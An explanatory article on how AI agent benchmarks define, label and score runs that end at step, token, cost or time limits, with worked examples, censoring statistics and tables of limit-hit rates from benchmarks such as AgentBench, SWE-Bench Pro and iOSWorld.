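# Agent benchmark runs that hit step, token or cost limits: how they are recorded and what the rates show

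## What happens when an agent's run reaches a limit?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, seeing the result, and choosing again. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each one. Each attempt by an agent at a task is called a run, or trajectory. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions, tools and memory, and enforces the rules for stopping. Those rules usually include a limit on at least one of steps, text processed, money or time. If a run ends because it reached a limit before the agent chose to stop, the ending is called limit exhaustion or budget exhaustion.

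### The agent loop

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building agents on its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. In the first step, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and the scaffold runs them and returns three failures. In the second, the model reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The fourth reply is plain text reporting that the bug is fixed. Because that reply contains no tool call, the scaffold ends the loop and returns the text as the result.

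Each pass through the loop is a step, which many scaffolds call a turn. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and the history so far, the model replies, the scaffold carries out whatever the reply requested, and the reply and the result are added to the history. Most limits are checked between these actions. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation framework Inspect, describes when each check happens. Inspect checks the tokens and money spent whenever the scaffold calls the model, and checks the number of steps as it records each one. It also checks the length of the conversation before a call, to avoid paying for another reply when the run is already at its limit. A time limit, by contrast, cancels the work at the first point where the program can be interrupted, which may be halfway through a step.

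A run can finish slightly over its token or money limit because the last reply may use more than was left.

### The kinds of limit

Benchmarks count different things as steps, so a "50-step limit" means little without a definition of a step. Anthropic's cap counts only steps that use a tool, so a cap of two would have stopped the example above just before the edit. Inspect has one limit for model replies and another for messages, which include the user's instructions and the tools' results, so one reply often produces several messages. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark where a main agent delegates work to subagents, a reply is one step however many tools it calls. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), where agents repair simulated power grids, counts changes to the grid and allows ten per run.

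Another kind of limit caps total tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, usually added up over every call in the run. The scaffold sends the history again at each step, so the same text is counted many times and the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the fiftieth call reads about 100,000 tokens, and the fifty calls together read about 2.5 million. Inspect lets evaluators reduce this effect by counting only the tokens that the model writes, or by giving the tokens it reads a lower weight.

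Context length is the most text that a model can take in at once. It limits the history itself (the 100,000 tokens in the example), not the running total. In *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark with eight environments, the only runs that ended at this limit were those of two older models that could hold 2,048 tokens. Some scaffolds now use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary as the history approaches the limit. The run can then continue, though Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

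A cost limit is in effect a token limit that depends on the model's prices. In UK AISI's sample prices, a million output tokens cost $0.50 from one model and $10 from another. Ignoring input costs, a $2 limit would buy four million output tokens from the first model and 200,000 from the second.

Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a run. It includes delays unrelated to the agent, such as waiting for an overloaded model provider, so Inspect also offers a "working" limit that excludes most waiting. Individual commands can have their own timeouts. UK AISI's example allows 15 minutes for a run and three minutes for each shell command, so that one hanging command does not use up all the run's time.

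Several limits normally apply at once, and the first one reached ends the run. Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, allowed each run an hour, a million tokens, 200 messages and 200 tool calls. The tool-call limit never ends a run, because every tool call adds messages and the agent reaches the message limit first. Which of the other three limits it reaches first depends on how it works. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation per step, and the whole conversation is counted again at each step, it would use up its million tokens on about the 32nd step, after some 64 messages and with perhaps most of the hour left. An agent that spends ten minutes of each step training a statistical model would run out of time after six steps. The researchers also stated the time, token and message limits in the agent's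 instructions, so it could in principle plan around them.

When several agents share the work, limits may apply at more than one level. *Async-RBench* caps the main agent at 100 replies and each subagent at 40, with an emergency cutoff of five million tokens for all agents combined. A run can continue after a subagent reaches its limit. In Inspect, if the main agent called the subagent as a tool, the main agent receives a message about the limit and carries on.

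### Why evaluators set limits

The most obvious reason to limit runs is cost, since money spent on long runs can't be spent on repeated ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median price of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, at about $800 in fees to model providers. In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive world models from video, one pass of nine methods over 222 tasks took 1,044 hours of agent time and cost about $9,700. The average run took about half an hour and cost roughly $5, though runs with the two most expensive models cost about $14. Mansutti and colleagues say they set their limits, ten changes to the grid and 40 minutes, to end overly long runs before time and fees grew too high. Even so, their evaluation cost about $978, and they ran each configuration only once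 per case, so they could not measure how much results vary between attempts.

Time matters separately from money, because evaluators often need results while a model is still new. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these runs would in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least a week or two, partly because of breakdowns and restarts.

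Some runs would never end without a limit, because nothing in the loop guarantees that a model will eventually send a reply with no tool request. UK AISI's guidance mentions models that get "stuck" on a task with no realistic prospect of finishing it, and commands that hang indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) treats the problem as a software design fault in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions with no effective bound on when it stops.

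*Aegis* (2025), a study of failures between agents and their environments, gives a reason for limits other than cost and runtime, which is that they "penalize inefficient reasoning". This makes the limit part of the test. An evaluator who only wants to save money would prefer that no run reach the limit, while one who wants to reward efficiency expects some runs to reach it and counts those as real failures. The *Aegis* researchers allowed 20 steps and 20,000 tokens per task and checked that every task was solvable within those limits. The check rules out impossible tasks but doesn't show that a reasonable agent has room to make a mistake and recover.

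### How a run can end

Benchmarks have their own names for the possible endings, and they draw the boundaries in different places, but most runs end in one of six ways:

- Success: the agent stops and its work passes the grader.
- Wrong answer: the agent stops, apparently satisfied, and its work fails.
- Giving up: the agent stops without finishing, with or without an explanation.
- Invalid action: the model's reply is in a format that the scaffold cannot read, or requests something that the environment does not allow. Some scaffolds end the run at that point, while others return an error message and let the agent try again.
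- Infrastructure error: the model provider fails, the machine crashes or the task itself is broken. Evaluators commonly repeat such runs.
- Limit exhaustion: the scaffold stops a run that was still going.

Wrong answers and giving up are both early stops, in which the agent chose to end the run before it had finished the task.

Some lists of outcomes mix how a run ended with why it failed. Liu and colleagues used a single category for runs that reached the maximum number of rounds and runs in which the model began repeating itself for many rounds. The evaluation framework *UniACE* (2026) separates these. It classifies an agent stuck in valid but useless actions under poor reasoning, has another category for reaching the maximum number of steps, and allows a failed run to have both labels. This seems better, since an agent can repeat itself and then stop on its own, or reach a limit without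 repeating itself.

### Censored runs

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks under a 50-step limit, and each solves six. On the other four, A submits wrong answers before reaching the limit, while B is still working when the scaffold stops it at step 50. All of these attempts score zero, so both agents finish with six out of ten. A higher limit would not have changed A's score, but B could have scored anywhere from six to ten.

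Statisticians call an observation like B's censored. In a medical trial, for example, researchers know only a minimum survival time for a patient who is still alive when the study closes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Let T* be the step at which the outcome of a run becomes settled, and C the step at which the limit falls. The evaluator observes only the smaller of the two, Z = min(T*, C), and an indicator Δ that equals 1 if the outcome was settled in time and 0 if it was not. A's run has Z = 12 and Δ = 1, and B's has Z = 50 and Δ = 0.

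B's record doesn't show the chance of success from the point where it stopped, which Raghu and colleagues write as q_Z. One could estimate q_Z by restarting the agent from that point many times and counting the successes, but benchmark developers can rarely afford to. Counting a cut-off run as a failure sets q_Z to zero, a shortcut that Raghu and colleagues also use and describe as pessimistic. If a benchmark is meant to measure what an agent can do within 50 steps, B's zero is correct. The missing probability matters when someone reads the score as a measure of whether B can do the task.

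Researchers who study how long algorithms take to run faced a similar problem long before language models, because they also stop slow runs at a cutoff. According to *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), most earlier work treated those runs as if they had finished at the cutoff, although the cutoff is only a lower bound on the true time. For agents, the result of the full run is unknown as well as its length. Reaching the limit is not always a bad result. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how long agents held off from an action that ended the run, and the censored runs were those in which the agent held off for all 20 steps.

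The standard methods for censored data require the cutoff to be independent of how the run was going. A step limit fixed in advance meets that condition. A monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless does not, and neither does a crash caused by the agent's own garbled output. Raghu and colleagues applied this distinction to 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online store. Of these, 163 reached an outcome, 145 stopped at the step limit, and 192 ended because the scaffold could not read the model's reply. They treated the 145 as censored and excluded the 192. They also count any fixed compute budget as independent, which is less clear for token limits. The step at which a fixed token budget runs out depends on how much text the agent has produced and read, and an agent in difficulty may well produce and read more.

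None of this shows what B was doing at step 50. It may have been repeating the same failing command since step 15, making steady progress halfway through the job, or about to submit a correct answer. METR checks after its runs whether the model had a sufficient token budget, which would be unnecessary if the ending alone showed this. If Anthropic's login example had been capped at two tool-using steps, the record would have contained one test run and two opened files, with no edit and three tests still failing, even though the agent would have made the repair in the next step.

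## How do benchmarks label and score a run that was cut off?

When a run reaches a limit, the evaluator must decide what reason to log for its ending and, independently, what to grade. In the login example, where the agent was stopped before its edit, the evaluator could log the limit and run the tests on the unrepaired code, log the limit and award zero without running any tests, or log only that the task failed. The score is zero in each case because the agent had not yet changed any code. The score can depend on these choices when the agent has done some or all of the work before reaching the limit.

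### Labels for the ending

*AgentBench*, first released in 2023, was an early attempt at standard labels. Liu and colleagues gave every run one of five:

- Complete: the task ended normally.
- Context Limit Exceeded: the history outgrew the model's context length.
- Invalid Format: the model did not follow the required reply format.
- Invalid Action: the reply had the right format, but the action it requested was invalid.
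- Task Limit Exceeded: the task is still unsolved when the agent reaches the "predefined maximum interaction rounds or begins to do repeated generations for many rounds".

"Complete" covers both right and wrong answers. "Task Limit Exceeded" combines runs that reached the round limit with runs that repeated themselves for "many rounds". The definition doesn't say how many rounds that is, and the benchmark's problems take an estimated 5 to 50. The Task Limit Exceeded rate therefore doesn't show how many runs used every round. The label also applies only when the problem is unsolved, so it partly reflects whether the agent succeeded.

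*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts runs that hit the step limit separately from runs that get stuck repeating an action. The benchmark has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as checking an expense claim, updating a spreadsheet and emailing the treasurer. A run ends cleanly when the agent issues a finish command. If the agent takes exactly the same action five times in a row, the scaffold raises a "got_stuck" signal. If neither happens within 30 steps, the scaffold stops the run and records that it hit the limit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit in 10% of runs and finished cleanly in 88%. EuroLLM-9B, a much smaller model, hit it in 58% and finished cleanly in 35%. The remaining 2% and 7% are presumably the stuck runs, which would count as limit endings under AgentBench's definition.

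The test for a stuck agent, five identical actions in a row, misses some loops. An agent that keeps switching between the same two files would continue to step 30 and count as a cap hit. Malformed replies can also lead to cap hits by using up steps. When a reply contains no valid action, the WorldBench scaffold repeats the format instructions and allows one retry. If the retry fails, the scaffold logs a malformed action, leaves the files unchanged and moves on to the next step. EuroLLM-9B averaged 5.1 malformed actions per task, so it may have lost about a sixth of its 30 steps this way.

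Ranaldi and colleagues also assign each failed run exactly one cause: wrong output, a collateral edit (a change to a file that the task did not concern), a cap hit, a malformed loop or an execution error. Some failed runs that hit the cap are therefore counted under another cause. EuroLLM-9B failed 89% of its runs, and 43% of those failures are labelled as cap hits, which is about 38% of all its runs. However, 58% of all its runs reached the cap. Even if every successful run (11%) was among them, at least about 9% of runs reached the cap, failed and were given another label. A limit-hit rate taken from the chart of failure causes would therefore be too low.

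Software benchmarks have an extra complication because an agent that runs out of budget usually leaves edited code behind. SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for repairing software, records how each run ended in a label called the exit status. If the agent issues the submit command, the status is "submitted". If a limit or an error ends the run first, SWE-agent tries automatic submission, which collects any changes the agent has made to the code and submits them for grading. If this works, the status includes both the submission and the reason the run ended, such as "submitted (exit_cost)" for a run that reached its cost limit. If it produces nothing, the status is just "exit_cost". *Reference Tables*, an analysis of SWE-agent logs by the software company nilenso, lists similar pairs for context length, total execution time, command timeouts, format errors and other errors.

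The same developers' smaller scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has a simpler scheme. Its code appears in an August 2025 blog post from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. Before each call to the model, the scaffold checks whether the run has reached its limit on steps (counted as model calls) or cost. If it has reached either, the scaffold raises an exception named LimitsExceeded, and that name becomes the exit status. A limit of zero means no limit. The defaults are no step limit and a cost limit of $3, while runs for the public leaderboard use 250 steps and $3. Because both limits produce the same status, a researcher would have to work out which one ended the run from the number of calls and the cost.

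The two scaffolds also handle badly formatted replies and command timeouts differently. In mini-SWE-agent, either one produces an error message and the agent tries again, while SWE-agent can end the run. A model that never produces a readable reply would therefore be labeled "exit_format" in SWE-agent but LimitsExceeded in mini-SWE-agent, after up to 250 attempts. Two studies using different scaffolds could report different limit-hit rates even with the same model, tasks and step limit.

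### What to grade

Agents A and B from the earlier example each solved six of ten tasks, but B was still working on the other four when the scaffold stopped it. If the evaluator gives cut-off runs zero, B scores 60%. With partial credit, B scores 80% if its work meets half the requirements on each of the four tasks. If the evaluator grades that work pass or fail, as usual, B scores between 60% and 100%, depending on how many of the four it had completed. If the evaluator drops the four runs, B scores six out of six, or 100%.

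Two 2026 papers spell out the rule for giving zero. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, tested a method for helping agents keep track of long tasks on four benchmarks, each with its own budget:

- ALFWorld, a simulated household: 50 actions.
- LOCA-Bench, a set of data and office workflows: 100 tool calls.
- RCA-100, which asks for the cause of a software system's failure: 50 turns, with at most 150 tool calls.
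- ClinDiag, which asks for a medical diagnosis: 30 tool calls.

A run that uses up its budget without succeeding counts as a failure and stays in the denominator. If the infrastructure fails, the researchers repeat the run and don't score the failed attempt.

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same rule to agents that answer questions from a hospital database. Each agent has 20 replies and 65,536 tokens of accumulated input, and scores zero if it uses up either without giving a valid final answer. The final answer and any empty or invalid replies count towards the 20, which leaves at most 19 for searching the records. Half of the questions have no supported answer, because the database lacks something the question assumes. The correct response is then an explicit null, backed by evidence from the records. Running out of replies doesn't count as declining to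 answer, so an agent that spends all 20 looking for a record that doesn't exist scores zero, as does one that makes the record up.

Repeating runs after infrastructure failures, but not after they hit a limit, makes sense if the limit is part of the task and the infrastructure failure is not. Agents can also cause delays and errors, so these need to be carefully separated from infrastructure failures. Both papers do this in about the same way. Luo and colleagues count an invalid action or a tool timeout against the agent's budget. Qiao and colleagues return database errors and timeouts to the agent as feedback, but do not count a turn when a connection failure yields no reply from the model. They report results only after resolving every failure of the infrastructure or of the model that judges the answers, so that no such failure is scored as zero or left out of the denominator. They also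 use the scores as rewards when training agents, and an unresolved failure during training halts the update because a zero would teach the model that its actions had been wrong.

The statistics on how agents interact with the database include counts of turns, tool calls, two kinds of format error, tool errors and tool timeouts, but not of runs that reached a limit. Runs that reached a limit and runs that gave a wrong answer both score zero in the success rate, and these counts don't distinguish them.

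UK AISI's Inspect documentation also distinguishes limits from errors. Inspect ends a run early when it reaches a limit but still scores it, though the documentation warns that the result is "nearly always" incorrect. A cut-off run can still pass if the grader inspects the files and the work is finished, but a grader that looks for a final answer will usually find none.

Luo and colleagues give zero to cut-off runs in ALFWorld, LOCA-Bench and RCA-100 alike, but this rule is harsher on the benchmarks that require the agent to submit its work. ALFWorld ends a run as soon as the goal is met, so a run cut off after 50 actions can't have completed the task, and grading its final state would also give zero. In LOCA-Bench, the agent must call a tool to claim that it is done before the official evaluator checks anything. An agent could complete the task on its 95th tool call, spend the last five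 double-checking, and fail. In RCA-100, an agent may have correctly identified the faulty component, but it gets no credit unless it submits an answer in time.

WorldBench grades the final state of the files whether the agent finished or hit the cap. An agent that made the right edits by step 12 and then reread its work until step 30 gets full credit. The August 2025 version of mini-SWE-agent passes on a patch only if the agent submits one. To submit, the agent runs a command that prints a completion marker followed by its code changes, and the scaffold takes everything after the marker as the patch. When a limit ends the run, the scaffold returns the label LimitsExceeded with an empty message, so the grader receives no patch even if the agent's working directory contains a correct fix.

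An agent could fairly easily reach a limit after finishing its edits but before submitting them. The SWE-bench post includes a chart of scores at lower step limits, which counts a run as unsolved until the agent submits. The post describes this as a slight simplification, since an agent may keep testing at length after making all its edits. The instructions for leaderboard runs tell the agent to submit when it has completed its work and can't make further progress. They don't mention the 250-step or $3 limits, so they give the agent no reason to submit sooner.

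A drawback of automatic submission is that it changes what the benchmark measures, because an agent can get full marks for a fix it would never have submitted as finished. That is probably fair if the question is whether the model can find the fix. Scoring cut-off runs as zero is closer to what someone needs if they plan to leave an agent unattended, since stopping at the right point is then part of the job.

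Partial credit is easiest to defend when a task consists of separate discoveries. AgentBench includes puzzles in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to reconstruct a strange story and is scored on how many plot points it has established. A run cut short by a limit can keep credit for the points it had found. Partial credit makes less sense for changes to files, where half an edit may be worse than none. Ranaldi and colleagues argue that measures of partial progress don't establish whether the final environment is correct. They require every check to pass and every unrelated file to remain unchanged. Luo and colleagues count a LOCA-Bench run as a success only if it gets full marks, even though the evaluator returns a numerical score.

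Dropping limit-ended runs is the hardest choice to justify. It removes the tasks that an agent found too long, so B's score rises to 100% because its four unfinished tasks no longer count, while A, which finished its four but got them wrong, stays at 60%. Dropping runs after infrastructure failures is less obviously unfair, but it can also remove long tasks disproportionately, because a longer run is more likely to hit an outage. Repeating those runs avoids the problem.

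### Exit statuses on SWE-Bench Pro

The logs that nilenso analysed show how automatic submission affects results. They cover four models from 2025, each run once on each of 730 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The table groups the 2,920 runs by what ended them. The numbers in parentheses count the runs that left no patch to grade.

| What ended the run | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 | All |
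|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent submitted | 643 | 538 | 595 | 438 | 2,214 |
| Cost limit | 14 | 23 (3) | 0 | 1 | 38 (3) |
| Context length | 2 | 0 | 29 | 72 (9) | 103 (9) |
| Total execution time | 4 (1) | 15 | 0 | 31 (13) | 50 (14) |
| Command timeout | 18 (1) | 69 (9) | 3 | 102 (24) | 192 (34) |
| Format error | 3 (1) | 44 (5) | 63 (10) | 12 (7) | 122 (23) |
| Other error | 46 (9) | 40 (22) | 39 (6) | 73 (53) | 198 (90) |
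| Exit command or blank status | 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 3 (3) |
| Tasks solved | 319 | 142 | 259 | 265 | 985 |

Cost, context length and total execution time are clearly limits on the run, and together they ended 191 runs, or 6.5%. The limits that Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached were mostly cost or time, while GLM 4.5 reached only the context limit. GPT-5 reached a limit more often than any other model, in 104 of its 730 runs (14%), nearly all of them through context length or time. Only one of those runs hit the cost limit, so a count of cost limits alone would miss the rest.

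Command timeouts are harder to classify because the time limit applies to a single command, not the whole run, but reaching it did end these runs. Counting them as limit endings doubles the total to 383, or 13% of runs, and raises GPT-5's rate to 28%. Either count is defensible if the researcher states which one was used.

There may also have been a step limit that has no status of its own. The longest runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both lasted 251 steps, which suggests a cap at 250. SWE-agent probably records runs that hit this cap as cost endings. Sonnet 4.5's longest run had 215 steps, so its 14 cost endings can't have come from the cap.

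Of the 38 runs that reached the cost limit, 35 still had a patch to grade, as did 165 of the 191 runs that reached any of the three limits. nilenso describes such runs as ones where the agent produced a submission and the scaffold also recorded an error, but the scaffold seems to have made most of these submissions itself. GLM 4.5 issued 595 submit commands and had 595 clean submissions, which leaves no commands for its 118 other runs with a patch. Sonnet 4.5 issued 656 submit commands and had 643 clean submissions, so it submitted at most 13 of its 75 other patches itself.

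The pass rate shows almost none of this, because a patch from a run that hit a limit is scored as a pass or a failure, just like one the agent chose to submit. Counting the runs without a submission doesn't show how many hit a limit either. Only 26 of those 176 runs ended at one of the three limits, and errors account for most of the rest.

The scoring rule could have changed the order of the models. GPT-5 solved 265 tasks and GLM 4.5 solved 259. GPT-5 had 82 patches from runs that reached one of the three limits, and GLM 4.5 had 29. Both totals may include successes from these patches, but nilenso gives no pass rate by exit status, so how many of them worked is unknown. If a scaffold had discarded them all, GPT-5's score would have been between 25.1% and its reported 36.3%. GLM 4.5 would have come out ahead if GPT-5 had lost at least seven more successes than GLM 4.5 did.

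## How often do runs end this way?

In the SWE-Bench Pro logs, limits ended 6.5% of runs, or 13% counting command timeouts. Other published limit-hit rates range from under 1% to over 80%. They vary because of differences in the agents, the size of the limit, the other ways a benchmark allows a run to end, and whether the evaluator divides by all runs or only failed runs.

### AgentBench's rates

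Liu and colleagues published the share of all runs that ended in each way for each of AgentBench's eight environments, averaged across models. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. They are still useful because the environments have very different rules for ending a run. Most runs labelled Task Limit Exceeded ended because they reached the round limit rather than because of repetition.

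| Environment | Task Limit Exceeded | Ended normally | Invalid format or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral Thinking Puzzles | 82.5% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Knowledge Graph | 67.9% | 30.1% | 0% |
| Web Browsing | 35.0% | 56.6% | 8.4% |
| Web Shopping | 27.8% | 54.9% | 17.2% |
| Operating System | 23.9% | 75.0% | 0.9% |
| House Holding | 22.1% | 13.1% | 64.1% |
| Database | 8.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| Digital Card Game | 0% | 51.2% | 48.7% |

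The card game and the puzzles have rates at opposite ends of the range because of their rules. In the card game, the agent commands four fish against a simple program's four, and every match ends under the game's own rules, so the scaffold never cuts one off. An agent that can't produce a legal move in five attempts loses immediately, and the run counts as an invalid reply.

In the puzzles, the agent can typically ask up to 25 questions. The instructions forbid it to end the game, give up or ask for a new game. Only a correct solution finishes the puzzle early, so almost every unsolved puzzle ends at the limit. The 82.5% mostly shows that the models couldn't solve the puzzles. If they had been allowed to stop after one guess, many of these failures would have been counted as wrong answers.

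In most of the other environments, the agent can end the run at any time. A Web Shopping run ends when the agent clicks "buy now", whether or not it has found the right product. An Operating System run ends when the agent gives an answer or declares the task finished, and it has eight rounds to do so. Knowledge Graph allows 15 actions, nearly twice as many, yet its runs hit the limit almost three times as often. This is probably partly because Liu and colleagues kept only questions that need at least five tool calls, so even a perfect solution uses at least a third of the budget.

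The 8% limit-hit rate for Database is misleadingly low. A reply that matches none of the required patterns fails the run immediately, and more than half of the runs ended that way. Excluding those runs raises the rate to 17%, and the same adjustment raises House Holding from 22% to 62%. House Holding also fails any agent that produces identical output three times in a row, so some of its limit endings probably came well before the maximum number of actions.

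A model can also have a low rate for one limit because many of its runs hit another limit first. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the lowest Task Limit Exceeded rate of all the models, at 15.2%, but a further 22.4% of its runs had already ended because the history outgrew its context length. The two rates add up to 37.6%, well above GPT-4's 22.6%.

Across all environments, Task Limit Exceeded accounted for 24.9% of runs by commercial models and 36.9% of runs by open models.

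### iOSWorld's failures

A more recent breakdown covers phone agents. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, built 26 iPhone apps containing the connected messages, bank records and travel plans of one fictional user. They wrote 133 tasks for agents to carry out in these apps:

- 27 single-app tasks, such as finding a restaurant and booking a table.
- 60 multi-app tasks, which carry information between two to eight apps.
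- 46 memory tasks, in which the agent must first work out something about the user, such as their most common taxi route.

Every run has a limit of 50 steps. A language model judges the whole run as a pass or a failure and scores it against a checklist of 4 to 13 items. Jang and colleagues sorted the failed runs using only the number of steps and the checklist score. They labelled a failed run "budget exhausted" if it used all 50 steps. If it stopped sooner, they labelled it "premature stop" if it met at least 67% of the checklist and "gave up" if it met less.

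The last two labels both cover early stops and are separated by a score threshold, so they reveal less about the agent's intentions than their names suggest. In one run labelled as a premature stop, GPT-5.4 correctly reported the fare for a ride but stopped after eight steps without tapping the button to request it, and scored 0.80. In a run labelled "gave up", Claude Opus 4.6 stopped planning a game day after 44 steps and scored 0.65, just under the threshold. Moving the threshold would shift runs between these two groups but would not change the number of exhausted runs.

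Five models failed a total of 422 runs when agents received both a screenshot and a text description of the screen. The agent exhausted its budget in 51% of these runs, gave up in 26% and stopped prematurely in 23%.

That does not mean that half of all runs hit the limit. Five models on 133 tasks make 665 runs, and 51% of 422 failures is about 215 runs, or 32% of the total. The same conversion works for each type of task, using the pass rates that Jang and colleagues report for each model:

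| Task type | Runs | Failures | Exhausted, as a share of failures | Exhausted, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-app | 135 | 29 | 14% | 3% (4 runs) |
| Multi-app | 300 | 229 | 55% | 42% (126 runs) |
| Memory | 230 | 164 | 52% | 37% (85 runs) |
| All | 665 | 422 | 51% | 32% (215 runs) |

Exhaustion makes up about four times as large a share of failures on multi-app tasks as on single-app tasks. As a share of all runs, it is about 14 times as common on multi-app tasks, because the agents rarely fail single-app tasks. The figure of 14% for single-app failures is based on only four runs.

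The 32% is a minimum. The breakdown covers only failures, so it leaves out any run that used all 50 steps and passed.

### When the two rates disagree

If only failed runs count as limit endings, the share of all runs that end at a limit is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that end at a limit. For iOSWorld, that is 63% × 51% = 32%.

Because the failure rate is part of the formula, one rate can rise while the other falls. Suppose an older model attempts 100 tasks and fails 80, 30 at the limit and 50 by stopping early. A newer model fails 40 of the 100, 20 at the limit and 20 by stopping early. Failures at the limit have fallen from 30% to 20% of all runs, but risen from 37.5% to 50% of failures. This happens whenever a better model reduces both kinds of failure but reduces early stops by a larger proportion.

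AgentBench's averages contain a real example. Commercial models had the lower limit-hit rate as a share of all runs, 24.9% against 36.9%. But they also had far fewer invalid replies, so Task Limit Exceeded made up 65% of their runs that did not end normally, against 61% for open models. (This isn't quite the share of failures, because runs that ended normally include wrong answers.)

Which of two benchmarks has the higher rate can also depend on whether limit endings are counted as a share of all runs or of failures. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was tested with a 200-step limit and hit it in 29 of 200 runs (14.5%), less than half of iOSWorld's 32%. It completed 153 tasks perfectly and failed the other 47. If none of the 29 runs was perfect, limit endings made up 62% of its failures, more than iOSWorld's 51%.

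The share of all runs that hit a limit is more useful for budgeting an evaluation or deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, while the share of failures that hit a limit is better for deciding what to fix first. Anyone who publishes either figure should also publish the failure rate so that readers can calculate the other.

### Rates from other recent benchmarks

Most software benchmarks set time limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired and re-ran Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with its own time limit. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), agents modify the software that companies use to run AI models for their customers. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares scaffolds on private coding tasks and allows 20 minutes per run. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents make a series of changes to their own earlier code, with a separate time budget for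 each stage. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has three tiers of difficulty and a limit of five hours.

Two other benchmarks limit the number of actions. *Mind2Act World* (2026) has agents control a simulated robot arm, and limits both their decisions and the simulated time. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) consists of 200 multiple-choice questions that agents answer using a water chemistry simulator.

| Benchmark and agents | Limit | Rate | Share of |
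|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Serve*, 11 models | 210 minutes and 350 steps | 2.4% | All runs, but counting only failures |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, all agents | 5 hours | 3.8% | All runs |
| *Harness or Model?*, one of six set-ups | 20 minutes | 20% | All runs |
| *Multi-step SWE*, all models | About 2 hours per stage | 12% | Failed stages |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, all agents | Set for each task | Over 50% | Failed runs |
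| *Mind2Act World*, Gemini-4-Argon | 150 decisions, plus simulated time | 0.7% | All runs |
| *Mind2Act World*, GPT-6 Astra | Same | 11.6% | All runs |
| *Mind2Act World*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Same | 42.2% | All runs |
| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Claude Opus and Sonnet | 24 steps | Over 60% | Failed runs |
| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Gemini Flash 3 | 24 steps | 58.5% | All runs |

The agents in the last two rows behaved very differently, although the rows look alike. Gemini Flash 3 reached step 24 without giving a final answer in 117 of its 200 runs. The Claude models reached step 24 in most of their failures, which are a smaller group, and had already committed to an answer by then.

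The software benchmarks with the most generous limits have the lowest rates. Agents on *SWE-Serve* have three and a half hours, and only 15 of 1,749 attempts failed at the time limit, with another 27 failing at the step limit. Difficulty also affects the rate. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 6.4% of runs on the hardest tier reached five hours, about twice the rate on the other two tiers.

Terminal-Bench's time limits are tighter. Task contributors set them based on their own use of time and computing power, and Buchanan and colleagues found that these estimates were sometimes too low. For version 2.1, they lengthened the time limits on four tasks so that the reference solution and tests would run reliably, with a margin of at least 1.5 times their observed needs. This allows enough time to run a known solution, but an agent also needs time to find one. The share of failures that were timeouts still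 varied from 18% to 68% between scaffolds, so the limits can't be the whole explanation.

The rates also differ in whether they include runs that reached the limit and passed. *SWE-Serve* counts those runs as successes, so its 2.4% is a minimum, like iOSWorld's 32%. In the *Harness or Model?* set-up shown in the table, 32 of 160 attempts (20%) reached the 20-minute limit, but 11 of the 32 left a patch that passed, so counting only failures would have given a rate of 13%. On Terminal-Bench, 11.8% of the timed-out runs that Buchanan and colleagues graded passed.

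Some evaluators also remove runs before calculating rates. Buchanan and colleagues wanted to keep infrastructure faults separate from the agents' behavior, so their breakdown of outcomes includes only passes, wrong answers and timeouts. They left out about 27% of the original runs. If 30% of the remaining runs had timed out, that would have been 22% of all the runs started. Leaving out the faults is reasonable when comparing agents, but it makes timeouts look more common than they were among all the runs started.

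The 12% in *Multi-step SWE* is the share of failed stages that came within five minutes of the time budget, so it may include some in which the agent stopped on its own before the limit. About 65% of all stages failed, so the 12% is roughly 8% of all stages. The share of failed stages that came this close to the limit was well above average for two models, Qwen 3.8 Max (39%) and MiMo 2.6 Pro (24%).

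Counting only one kind of limit can miss most of the runs that end at a limit, as it did for GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Mind2Act World*, GPT-6 Astra used up its 150 decisions in 29 of 900 runs (3.2%) and ran out of simulated time in another 75. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the decision limit more often than the time limit (286 runs against 94).

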